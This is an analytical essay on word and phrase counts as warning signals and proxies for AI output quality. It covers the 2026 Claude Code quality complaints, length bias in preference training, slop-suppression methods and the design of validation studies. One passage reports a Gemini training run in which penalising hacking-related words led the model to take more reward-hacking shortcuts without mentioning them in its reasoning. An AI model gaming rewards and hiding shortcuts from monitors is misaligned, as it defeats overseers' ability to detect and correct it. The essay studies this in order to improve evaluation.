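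## Phrase counts as a warning signal: the Claude Code complaints of 2026

A phrase count that measures quality poorly can still be a useful warning signal if it rises when something goes wrong. In spring 2026 a programmer used counts this way on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands with little supervision. The counts rose, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had made the tool worse, though the confirmed faults match the counts less closely than this suggests.

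### What the session logs showed

The complaint became widely known because Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted it on GitHub, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported. The full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session logs from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file). The first three rows of the table are rates per 1,000 tool calls.

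| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "simplest" in the model's output | 2.7 | – | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait", "let me reconsider") | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |

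The analysis treats "simplest" as a sign that the model was trying to do the least work, and self-corrections as a sign that it had stopped resolving contradictions before writing. Neither reading is certain, although OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after planted errors. The last three rows are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's wording. A model that edits files without reading them will probably break things.

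However, the first period has little data for a baseline. The analysis's percentages imply that it contains only about 16,000 of the tool calls and fewer than 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 edits between 8 and 23 March. Files read per edit also fell during that supposedly good period, from 21.8 in its first few days to 5.2 in the week of 9 February.

### The list of stopping phrases

The analysis reports 173 matches to a list of excuses and stopping phrases after 8 March, and none before. The matches come from a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically, in this case whenever the model ends its turn. The script searches the model's last message for 49 patterns, including "pre-existing", "known limitation", "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the model to continue.

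The total is a little uncertain because the analysis gives 173 in its summary, but its categories add up to 149 and its daily log to 176. These differences hardly matter next to a rise from zero, so it is more important to establish what the zero means.

According to benvanik, every phrase on the list was added in response to a specific incident. A list built from one period's failures will get more hits in that period than in an earlier one, even if the model failed equally often in both but in different words. And benvanik doesn't describe searching the older logs for these phrases. The "before" figure seems to come from the hook's own log, which can't contain hits from before the hook existed.

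The published script could not have worked in the first period. It reads the model's message from the `last_assistant_message` field and exits if the field is empty. According to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog, the field was added in the version of 18 February. An earlier script might have found the message some other way, and the hook could have been running silently between 18 February and 8 March, but nothing in the analysis shows that it was.

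The analysis also contradicts itself on whether the behaviour was new. According to the text, the model never did these things in the good period, but the summary table lists six occasions before 8 March when the user had to correct the model for disowning a problem, and 13 afterwards, over fewer prompts.

The logs went back to 30 January, so it would have been easy to run the 49 patterns over all of them and replace the zero with an actual count. The list would still have been biased towards finding matches in the later period. The matches would also have needed checking by hand, because some would come from a model correctly calling an old bug "pre-existing".

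### The two timelines

According to the analysis, the decline was due to reduced thinking and coincided with a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. In the logs, this change reached more than half of the reasoning blocks on 8 March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April as bcherny on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He said that the change affected only the display, not the thinking itself. He named two other changes that could have reduced thinking: adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and a lower default for "effort", the setting that trades thinking against speed.

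On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it identified three product changes that had made Claude Code worse: the lower default effort setting, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a limit on the length of the model's messages.

| Date (2026) | In the logs | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with the new model, Opus 4.6 |
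| Week of 16 February | Files read per edit fall to 2.8, from 5.2 the week before | |
| Late February | Estimated thinking is 67% below its starting level | |
| 4 March | | Default effort drops from high to medium |
| 5–12 March | Thinking text disappears from the logs | Claude Code stops displaying the thinking |
| 8 March | First reported hits on the phrase list | |
| 18 March | 43 hits, the most on any day | |
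| 26 March | | A bug starts discarding earlier reasoning in sessions that have been idle for over an hour |
| 1 April | Logs end | |
| 7 April | | Anthropic reverses the effort change |
| 10 April | | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| 16–20 April | | A length limit on messages is in force |

The drop in files read per edit and most of the drop in thinking came more than two weeks before the earliest fault in the postmortem. To estimate thinking length, benvanik used the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. The two lengths had a correlation of .971 in the 7,146 blocks where both were visible, so this proxy, at least, had been checked. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after the thinking became invisible. By the analysis's own figures, thinking did not shrink when Anthropic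 hid it, which supports Cherny's account and undercuts the main claim.

It is less clear when the self-corrections began to rise. Their rate nearly doubled in the second period, most of which precedes 4 March, but the analysis gives no weekly figures. The user was running many more sessions by early March, so the last few days may dominate the average.

The length limit came after the logs ended, and the bug overlaps with only their last week. The effort default is therefore the only fault acknowledged in the postmortem that could explain what happened between 8 and 23 March, when most of the phrase hits occurred. But the person who wrote the analysis said on Hacker News, in the discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, that the sessions ran at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If so, neither the effort default nor either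 of Cherny's explanations fits.

The settings may not have stayed the same throughout, though. Anthropic's changelog shows that the 10 March version removed the "max" level, which later returned, and fixed a bug where unrelated settings changes could reset the effort level. Outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how much effort these sessions used.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the symptoms in the analysis aligned closely with the three causes, though the postmortem did not verify every claim. The symptoms resemble what less thinking or lost reasoning would produce, but the dates match much less closely. A count that rises for some other reason will look like a valid warning if a real fault appears in the same weeks.

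### Other things that changed

A change of model could explain why "simplest" became more common, even if nothing was wrong with the product. Opus 4.6 came out partway through the baseline period, so the earliest logs must come from a different model with its own typical wording. A programmer at Amazon wrote in the *Issue* thread that "simplest fix" appeared often as soon as they tried Opus 4.6, and that they went back to Opus 4.5. They were using the model through Amazon's own service, which Anthropic's changes to Claude Code should not have affected, though this is only an anecdote.

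The user's workflow also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, it was five to ten or more, across ten projects. Subagents, which are agents that other agents start, made 26% of the requests in March. If a subagent reads a file and reports back, and the main agent then edits that file, the edit may count as one made without reading. More parallel sessions also mean less attention for each and perhaps vaguer instructions. The code had also grown, by 191,000 lines in a single weekend, and one commenter suggested that the model was struggling with a mess earlier agents had made.

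benvanik acknowledges the expansion but attributes much of the extra cost to the decline, pointing out that requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March while the number of prompts hardly changed. The February figure can't be right. It shows 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The true increase must be a good deal smaller.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model under study, wrote the analysis. This doesn't invalidate the counts, which anyone with the logs could repeat, but the interpretation is one-sided. The analysis also compares the user's vocabulary before and after 8 March. It treats increases in "read" and "review" and decreases in "test" and "commit" as signs of decline. It reports a 642% rise in the user's use of "simplest", which works out at about four uses before and 19 after. In a first-person closing note, Claude asks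 Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think".

Nobody rated the code blind. The interruptions come closest to a human judgement of quality, but they come from a user who already believed that the model had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a rival explanation, habituation, in which people grow used to a tool and start to notice its flaws. A commenter in the *Issue* thread found 4.4 times as many expletives per word in their own recent messages and concluded that either the model had got worse or they had become less patient. Counting the model's words instead of the user's has an advantage here, because a user's habituation can't change how often the model writes "simplest". But habituation can still affect which of the model's phrases a user notices and puts on a list.

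### What the evaluations missed

Despite these weaknesses, the users who complained were right that something was wrong. Willison (2026), an independent developer, read the postmortem as confirming that their complaints were based on real problems, in the software around the models rather than in the models themselves. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults. An independent tracker of Claude Code's performance still showed "Nominal" on 6 April, when the lower effort default and the bug were both in effect.

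Tests can miss problems that users see. This bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task from start to finish would probably never trigger it. An unrelated display change also suppressed it in most of the sessions where Anthropic's staff might have noticed it. Logs of real work include such cases, but Anthropic says that users' feedback and specific, reproducible examples led it to the causes, and phrase counts don't provide either of these.

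In his second public reply, Cherny discussed five transcripts sent in by another user. He reported that effort was already high on every request, and that the turns in which the model had made things up contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Unlike the session-log analysis, this comparison matched particular errors to the reasoning on the same turn. It supports the suspicion that too little thinking was doing harm, and it points to adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not list as a cause. However, five transcripts are very few, and one user who switched adaptive thinking off reported similarly poor results afterwards.

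Measures of the code itself were also inconclusive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This measures code quality more directly than any phrase count, but Nolan doesn't explain how the firm combined the three. He also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Those figures compare two models and show almost no difference, so they are not evidence of a sudden decline in Claude Code.

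### The 25-word limit

The last of the three faults came from an attempt to limit word counts. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

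A drop in one of several evaluations could be due to chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in both models. Either way, the original tests had shown only that the limit did no harm on what they covered.

A phrase count would have missed this fault and shown an improvement instead. Suppose a model writes 60 words between tool calls and uses "simplest" once in every 10,000 words. It then uses the word 6 times per 1,000 tool calls, close to the highest rate in the session logs. If the text between calls is cut to 25 words, the rate falls to 2.5, slightly below the rate in the good period, even if the model still uses the word once in every 10,000 words and its code has become worse. The self-correction rate would fall for the same reason. Dividing by words instead of tool calls would remove this false improvement, but it still wouldn't show that the code had become worse.

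## What happens when a counted feature is rewarded, penalised or banned

Anthropic's 25-word limit changed a count by instruction. Developers can also change one by picking replies with high counts, by training on it or by banning words outright. Any of these weakens the evidence that the count tracks quality. A correlation with human ratings comes from ordinary replies and describes replies like those. Selecting for a high count favours texts that have one for the wrong reason, and these may have been too rare in the original sample to affect the correlation much. (This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

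### Picking the reply with the highest count

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, and raters score the answers from 1 to 9:

| Reply | Share of replies | Checking phrases | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 60% | 0 | 5 |
| A real check | 38% | 2 | 7 |
| Stuck repeating "let me double-check" | 2% | 6 | 3 |

Across ordinary replies, the number of checking phrases correlates with the ratings at .51, which is fairly high for a word count. The model then writes several replies, and a program keeps the one with the most checking phrases.

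| Replies to choose from | Average phrases in the chosen reply | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

When the program chooses from four replies, it usually picks one with a real check, and the rating improves. With 16, the count is three and a half times its starting value, but the rating is hardly better than at the start. With 64, there is a 73% chance that at least one reply is stuck, and the program always picks a stuck reply if there is one. A validation sample of 100 replies would contain about two stuck ones on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none.

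In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of selecting replies for length. They had a small language model write eight replies to each prompt, kept the longest and had a panel of models, prompted to act as judges, compare it with an ordinary reply. On general questions, average length rose from 100 to 141 tokens, and the longest replies won 48% of the comparisons. In dialogues, average length doubled and the longest replies won 52%. Neither win rate differs detectably from 50%. On technical questions, the longest replies did win more often, at 57%, although the judges may have favoured length for its own sake.

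Selecting on a surface feature sometimes works, as it did when Yang and colleagues chose training traces by LIMO's keyword score. The original correlation between the feature and quality can't show whether selection will work, so someone has to rate the selected replies.

### Nonsense essays with high marks

Essay-scoring software can give high scores to nonsense, as a program called the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) demonstrated. Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, worked on it with students from MIT and Harvard. Given the keyword "privacy", BABEL produced a complete essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences. The essay scored 5.4 out of 6, according to *Computer Writer Vs. Computer Grader* (2014), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation.

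Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the generator was meant to show that students could get a high score from several different programs by putting the right proxies into any paper, however incoherent. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* lists e-rater's scores for 38 of the generated essays. One other essay in the test got a zero, with a notice that it was off topic or unreadable and a warning that it was too long to score accurately, so the program may have rejected it for its length rather than for making no sense.

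BABEL is compatible with the high correlations between such programs and human markers, because few students hand in fluent gibberish and a validation study on real essays would contain hardly any. Students also can't run a generator in an exam room, though they can memorise impressive words and stock sentences. Researchers at ETS, the testing organisation behind e-rater, later described a warning flag for BABEL's essays. Such a flag may detect one generator's patterns without making the score depend on meaning. The short-answer scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested is a more promising response, since it checks for specified behaviours.

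### Length in early preference training

Training changes what a model writes, whereas selection picks among replies it already writes. In early preference training, developers used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to write replies that got high scores from a reward model. The replies also got longer, which developers mostly dismissed as a side effect.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the higher reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three collections of preferences, sorted the replies from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also ran the same training with a reward that depended only on length:

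$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the reply's length and $L$ is the target length, so the reward is highest when the two are equal.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
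| Wins over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is rough because few replies from before and after training were close enough in length to compare. A gentler version of the training gave 15%. Technical questions are the exception, perhaps because the replies to them were already close to the length limit.

Extra length alone doesn't explain the wins in the last two rows. On general questions, replies from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight ordinary replies averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a training penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also helped. Repetitive filler would have incurred this penalty, so the model had to lengthen its replies with more description. Without the penalty, replies grew to 167 tokens and the win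 rate fell to 53%, which suggests that a crude reward can do some good if something else blocks the easiest way to earn it.

The bias towards longer replies began in the preference data, where it was slight. Raters of the general questions chose the longer reply 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for different replies to the same question had a correlation of .72 with length.

One remedy is to balance the data so that the preferred reply is shorter as often as it is longer. This worked very well on technical questions, where the correlation between reward and length fell from .55 to −.09. The resulting chatbot wrote shorter replies than the starting model but beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons. On general questions, however, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, and in dialogue its scores still correlated with length at .62.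 Subtracting a length penalty from the reward often stopped the training from working.

That work dates from 2023, and its models were small even by the standards of the time. Evaluators have since adopted length-controlled win rates, and Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models, which helped a little with length. For mathematics, developers can reward correct final answers instead of using a model of people's preferences. In one training run that did this, the word "wait" disappeared from the model's output while accuracy rose.

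### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Penalising a feature can hide the behaviour behind it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case that Google reported in October 2026. The behaviour was *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google penalised shortcuts during training, but in one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

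*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

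With the penalty, the solutions contained more signs of hacking than before. Anyone monitoring the reasoning only with a cue list would have missed this and concluded from the word count in the first row that the penalty was working well.

The three figures also give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts the model mentioned. If the run began with 100 shortcuts and their number rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions did, then the number mentioned fell from 89 to 80 and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The model therefore mentioned only about a tenth fewer shortcuts, while its use of the vocabulary fell by 61%. Presumably it also wrote about the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in other words.

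At the start of training, a cue list might well have passed a validation study, because the model mentioned about 89% of its shortcuts and a complete list could have caught those mentions. By the end, the model took more shortcuts, and even a perfect list would have missed more than a third of them. The model probably came to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts because, if a grader reads the reasoning, a reply that admits to a shortcut is easier to penalise, so training favours replies that take the same shortcut without mentioning it.

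In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. But the runs were small, and "signs of reward hacking" in a solution are themselves a proxy. Cheng observes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other developers' models. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

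### A perfect score for a repetitive post

Prose checkers put milder pressure on a text, since a writer or model can revise until the warnings stop. Eric Tramel, a research scientist at Nvidia, built one and described it in *Slop Guard*. The first version looked for about 80 overused words, such as "delve" and "seamless", and about 50 stock phrases. It also checked for patterns such as long runs of bullet points and sentences of very even length. It gave each text a starting score of 100 and subtracted 2 points for each listed word and 3 for each phrase.

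Tramel ran the checker on a blog post about search software that an AI agent had helped to write, and the post scored a perfect 100. A reader then pointed out that it was repetitive, with phrases like "keywords, not questions" and "terms, not questions", and short verdicts such as "Useful, but incremental." Each word in those phrases is harmless, and the checker had no rule for the construction. Tramel doesn't say whether the agent had already revised the post to satisfy the checker. If it had, the score resulted from that revision and wasn't evidence of the prose's quality; if it hadn't, the checker's list was just missing a rule.

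The revised checker has rules for these constructions and penalises repetition more heavily. The first "X, not Y" in a text has a weight of 1, the second 3.5 and the third 6. The score is

$$100 \, e^{-0.04 d}$$

where $d$ is the weighted total of penalties per 1,000 words. The blog post now gets 45 and an unedited chatbot article 12, while five of seven essays by well-known technical writers, all from before 2020, get 81 or more. But Tramel had aimed to put the blog post at about 50, so its 45 isn't an independent test.

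The other two essays show a drawback of the new rules. Peter Norvig's scores 63, and a 1986 lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming scores 39, below the post that the reader had complained about. Tramel attributes the lecture's score to its length, because ordinary habits of speech accumulate over 14,000 words. The rising weights probably contribute too, because if a text doubles in length and uses "X, not Y" at the same rate, its penalty for that construction per 1,000 words more than doubles. Across 9,000 old newspaper texts, the score correlated only weakly with length (−.13), so the problem may mostly affect very long texts.

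Tramel suggests using the score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, arguing that a model could raise it only by avoiding the patterns, whereas it might learn to exploit a model judge's biases. This is true of the listed patterns, but Tramel concedes that a model might learn to avoid exactly those and develop new ones. The blog post looked to its reader much like an example of this. Used alone, the score would also reward very short texts, because they contain nothing to penalise.

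### Suppressing thousands of phrases

Removing stock phrases doesn't have to damage the writing. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared several ways of doing it. They had a model write 2,000 stories and listed the words and phrases that it used far more often than human writers do. Gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often. (The ratio is so large partly because people hardly ever use the name.)

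The crudest method, *token banning*, stops the model from choosing the first token of a listed phrase. If the software splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". The *Antislop Sampler* instead lets the whole phrase appear, then goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and samples again. At moderate settings it allows a phrase if no plausible alternative exists, so a model can still write about tapestries when a user asks for an essay on them. But it slowed generation by 69% to 96%.

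The remaining methods fine-tune the model so that it stops preferring the phrases. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a standard technique that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected continuation. Paech and colleagues developed an alternative, *final token preference optimization* (FTPO), which raises several alternatives at once, stops pushing when they are far enough ahead and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to where it was. These are the results for Gemma with a list of 8,000 patterns:

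| Method | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality (of 100) | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The two trained models would show about the same improvement on a phrase count, but one of them writes much worse than before. Token banning lowered the quality score to 28, and the output had misspellings, broken grammar and repetition. The sampler removed every listed pattern, and its output scored slightly higher for quality than the original model's.

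With shorter lists, FTPO also sometimes scored higher than the original model. Gemma's score rose to 68.9 with 2,000 patterns, and the score of Mistral-Small, another open model, rose from 72.9 to 74.6 with 1,000. On long stories, which a different judge scored, Gemma did slightly worse than before with the shorter lists and slightly better with the longest. Llama-3.3-70B was harder to train safely. FTPO removed only 66% of the patterns from that model's writing, and its score fell by about one point.

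GPT-5 gave the quality scores in the table, and Paech and colleagues ask others to repeat the test with human raters. The large losses are believable, because a model judge can recognise broken spelling. The small gains are less believable, because GPT-5 hardly agreed with Shaib's copy-editors about which texts were slop, and a judge that doesn't penalise stock phrases won't reward their removal. The safest reading is that suppression can remove most of the listed phrases without harm that GPT-5 would detect.

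The count of listed phrases also can't show what replaced them. In one example from the training data, the alternatives to "Elara" are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". If the new model called every heroine Nadia instead, the suppression rate would be the same, and readers would soon find the stories just as repetitive. The vocabulary scores are some evidence against this kind of substitution on a large scale. Repeating the original comparison with human writing on the new model's stories would test for it more directly.

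### When the word itself is the problem

When readers are tired of the name "Elara", a developer who bans it wants to remove the name itself. If the name disappears and the stories are otherwise unchanged, the ban has succeeded, so counting the name measures that success directly. Penalising a word such as "hack" in a reasoning trace is different because the developer wants to remove the shortcuts that the word describes. The model could stop mentioning those shortcuts and still take them, so a lower count would not by itself show that the penalty had worked.

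Even where the word itself is the target, somebody has to check that readers dislike it, because frequency alone doesn't show this. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes an experiment in which Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University paid people to choose between outputs, as raters do for AI companies. Overall, the raters preferred outputs that contained typical AI buzzwords. They tended not to prefer those with "delve" or "nuanced", perhaps because both words had become notorious as signs of ChatGPT. A ban on the full list of buzzwords would have removed words these raters liked along with the two they didn't. But the raters compared only two outputs at a time, and readers may come to dislike a word they first liked after seeing it in many replies.

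Whether a change in wording is a success depends on its purpose. When apologies almost disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals, a falling count of "sorry" would have shown success to a company that wanted to spare users the apologies. A company that wanted fewer refusals would have had to check whether the model did what the user asked, as Google checked the solutions as well as the reasoning.

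## Designing a validation study for conversational behaviour

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and the share of replies containing a listed hedge rises from 25% to 35%. The new version may soften its claims more often, or it may just use the listed words more often for other purposes. A study with human raters can show which explanation is right, if the evaluator plans it around the developer's decision about whether to hold the update back.

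### The claim and the pass mark

The evaluator first defines the construct precisely enough to settle the hard cases. If hedging means softening a claim, the evaluator has to decide whether "you may want to restart the router" is a hedge, and whether a hedge quoted from the user counts. Otherwise raters will settle such cases differently, and the count will look less accurate than it is.

Evaluators also state in the plan whether they will use the score to judge individual replies or to compare model versions. A count that is often wrong about individual replies can still be used to compare versions, provided the evaluators know how often it is wrong on each version.

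The decision also determines the pass mark. If a real rise of 5 points would be enough to hold the update back, a study that measures the change only to within 7 points is too small. The evaluator might also require the count to predict the ratings better than reply length does, and to reach a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.85 on each version. These numbers are examples, but the evaluator should write down the real ones before anyone sees the ratings, because someone who has just obtained a kappa of .55 can easily find reasons why it is good enough.

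### Choosing the replies

Both model versions should answer the same user messages, so that a difference in topic isn't mistaken for a difference in behaviour. The messages should cover the topics and conversation lengths the claim is about. The sample should include replies with high counts, low counts and no listed phrases, because an evaluator who checks only flagged replies will find the false hits but none of the hedges the phrase list missed.

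Using a metric's counts to choose which replies to rate distorts the results unless the evaluator corrects for it. If the hedge counter, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.875, flags 2,500 of 10,000 replies, raters would mark 60% of the flagged replies as hedged and about 7% of the others. If they rate 250 from each group, they will find about 150 hedged replies among the flagged ones and 17 among the rest, so the counter will seem to catch 90% of hedged replies. But each unflagged reply in the sample represents 30 replies, and each flagged one only 10. With those weights, the counter catches about 1,500 of 2,000 hedged replies, or 75%.

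The precision of these figures depends more on the number of hedged replies in the sample than on its total size. With 100 hedged replies, the evaluator can estimate a sensitivity of 0.75 to within about 8 percentage points, but with 10 the margin is about 27 points.

### Two designs for blind rating

The usual rules of blind, duplicate rating apply. Raters also need to see the conversation up to each reply, and replies from the two versions need to be mixed in random order.

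A study of customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did much of this well. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to rate how human workers behaved after taking over 7,541 chats from an AI agent. To check the judge, they drew 500 chats at random for each measure. Two research assistants labelled these chats without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which experimental group each chat came from, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge's agreement with the final labels, measured by kappa, was .88 for empathy and ranged from .82 to 1.00 across all the measures.

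However, the assistants used the same rubric and examples that the judge had in its prompt. The high kappa therefore shows that the judge applies the rubric as trained people do, but not whether customers would find the same messages empathic. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the assistants agreed before their discussion.

Random sampling also left few chats that the software handed to workers because the customer was upset. One of the study's main findings is that workers put less effort into these chats. They made up 13% of the total, so a random 500 would include only about 64, and the study reports no separate kappa for them. A sample of 250 of these chats and 250 others would have tested whether the judge was equally accurate on both.

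Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA*, used a smaller but more deliberately varied sample to test the metrics in Lexara, a toolkit for evaluating chatbots that answer questions about data with charts and text. They chose 120 replies to cover low, middle and high scores, several kinds of task and several kinds of ambiguity in the user's request. Two people rated every reply on every metric, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from .45 to .80. For the text metrics, the rank correlation with the average human rating ranged from .57 to .82.

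The sampling is worth copying, but the choice of raters is questionable. Both had taken part in a two-week trial of Lexara, and the researchers had trained them on ten practice items. Some of the 120 replies came from the same trial, so the raters may already have seen them with their scores. Palani and Setlur acknowledge that familiarity could have raised the agreement, and they recommend independent, blinded raters for future work. They defend their choice as a way to reduce noise and cite a kappa of .81, but that matches their figure for an earlier review of reference answers, not for the ratings.

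A sample of 120 replies is also too small to estimate correlations precisely within subgroups. A correlation of .57 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .44 to .68 with all 120 replies, but .26 to .77 with a subgroup of 30.

### Holding out data

Before anyone studies the ratings, the evaluator should divide the conversations into one part for building the cue list and another for a single final test. A list revised to correct its mistakes on one set of replies will fit those replies better than new ones. All replies to the same user message belong in the same part.

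Holding out data matters even more when software builds the metric. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates Page's essay-scoring method. A language model proposes criteria for a particular kind of output, such as whether a travel plan covers safety. The software adds candidate metrics from a bank of 48 existing ones, and a regression on fewer than 100 human ratings selects and weights about five from the combined set.

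On held-out data from five tasks, the combined metrics had a Kendall's tau of .15 to .38 with human feedback, using Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. A single judge given the original raters' instructions had a tau of .03 to .33. The combined metrics' advantage over the single judge was large for product descriptions (.38 against .27) and negligible for the helpfulness of chatbot replies (.342 against .334).

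Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings, which is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but agreement was only modest at that point, and the final test requires additional ratings. With few ratings and many candidate metrics, some will fit by luck. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the combined metric for travel plans, fitted on 37 ratings, had a held-out correlation of −.03, compared with .20 for the single judge. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one model work less well when another runs them, so the metrics need to be checked again if the judge model changes.

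### Baselines, edits and synthetic damage

On the held-out replies, the evaluator tests whether the count predicts the human ratings better than reply length, a score based only on the user's message, or the most common cue alone. If "may" by itself predicts the ratings as well as the whole list does, the other cues do not improve the prediction.

Comparing responses with edited copies shows which changes affect a hedge count. Removing a hedge should lower the count. Replacing "perhaps" with "I wouldn't swear to it" should leave it unchanged, but the count will fall if the list of hedges lacks that phrase. Moving a meeting from June to May shouldn't change the count either, but a program that ignores capitalization will count "May" as a hedge.

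Ryan and colleagues tested their combined metrics in two ways. They had a language model make outputs worse, and the metrics gave the worse version a lower score in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. They also measured how far scores moved after rewrites meant to preserve quality. An evaluator needs both results, because a metric that gave every reply the same score would pass the second test without detecting any differences in quality.

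Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, use damaged text in place of human ratings. A language model rewrites a good reference text at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A metric does well if its scores fall as the damage increases. To test the method, they used it to rank several versions of seven metrics and compared the ranking with one based on human judgements.

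The two rankings correlated at up to .96 for questions answered in Czech. The correlation ranged from .04 to .83 for summaries, depending on which model degraded the text and how it was prompted, and from .28 to .49 for translation from English into Czech. One of the best translation results was partly accidental, because a standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters and so came last in both rankings.

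An evaluator could adapt the method to conversation by asking a model for replies at six levels of sycophancy. However, the model might express sycophancy through stock phrases such as "What a brilliant question!", which are the kind of phrases a phrase-count metric includes. Failing this test would therefore be a good reason to drop a metric, but a pass wouldn't show that it works on subtler flattery. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task may still need some human labels to confirm that the method works.

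### Correcting the rate for false hits and misses

Once raters have labelled a sample, the evaluator can correct the count. If a share $\theta$ of replies really hedge, the program flags some of them correctly and some of the others by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

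$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

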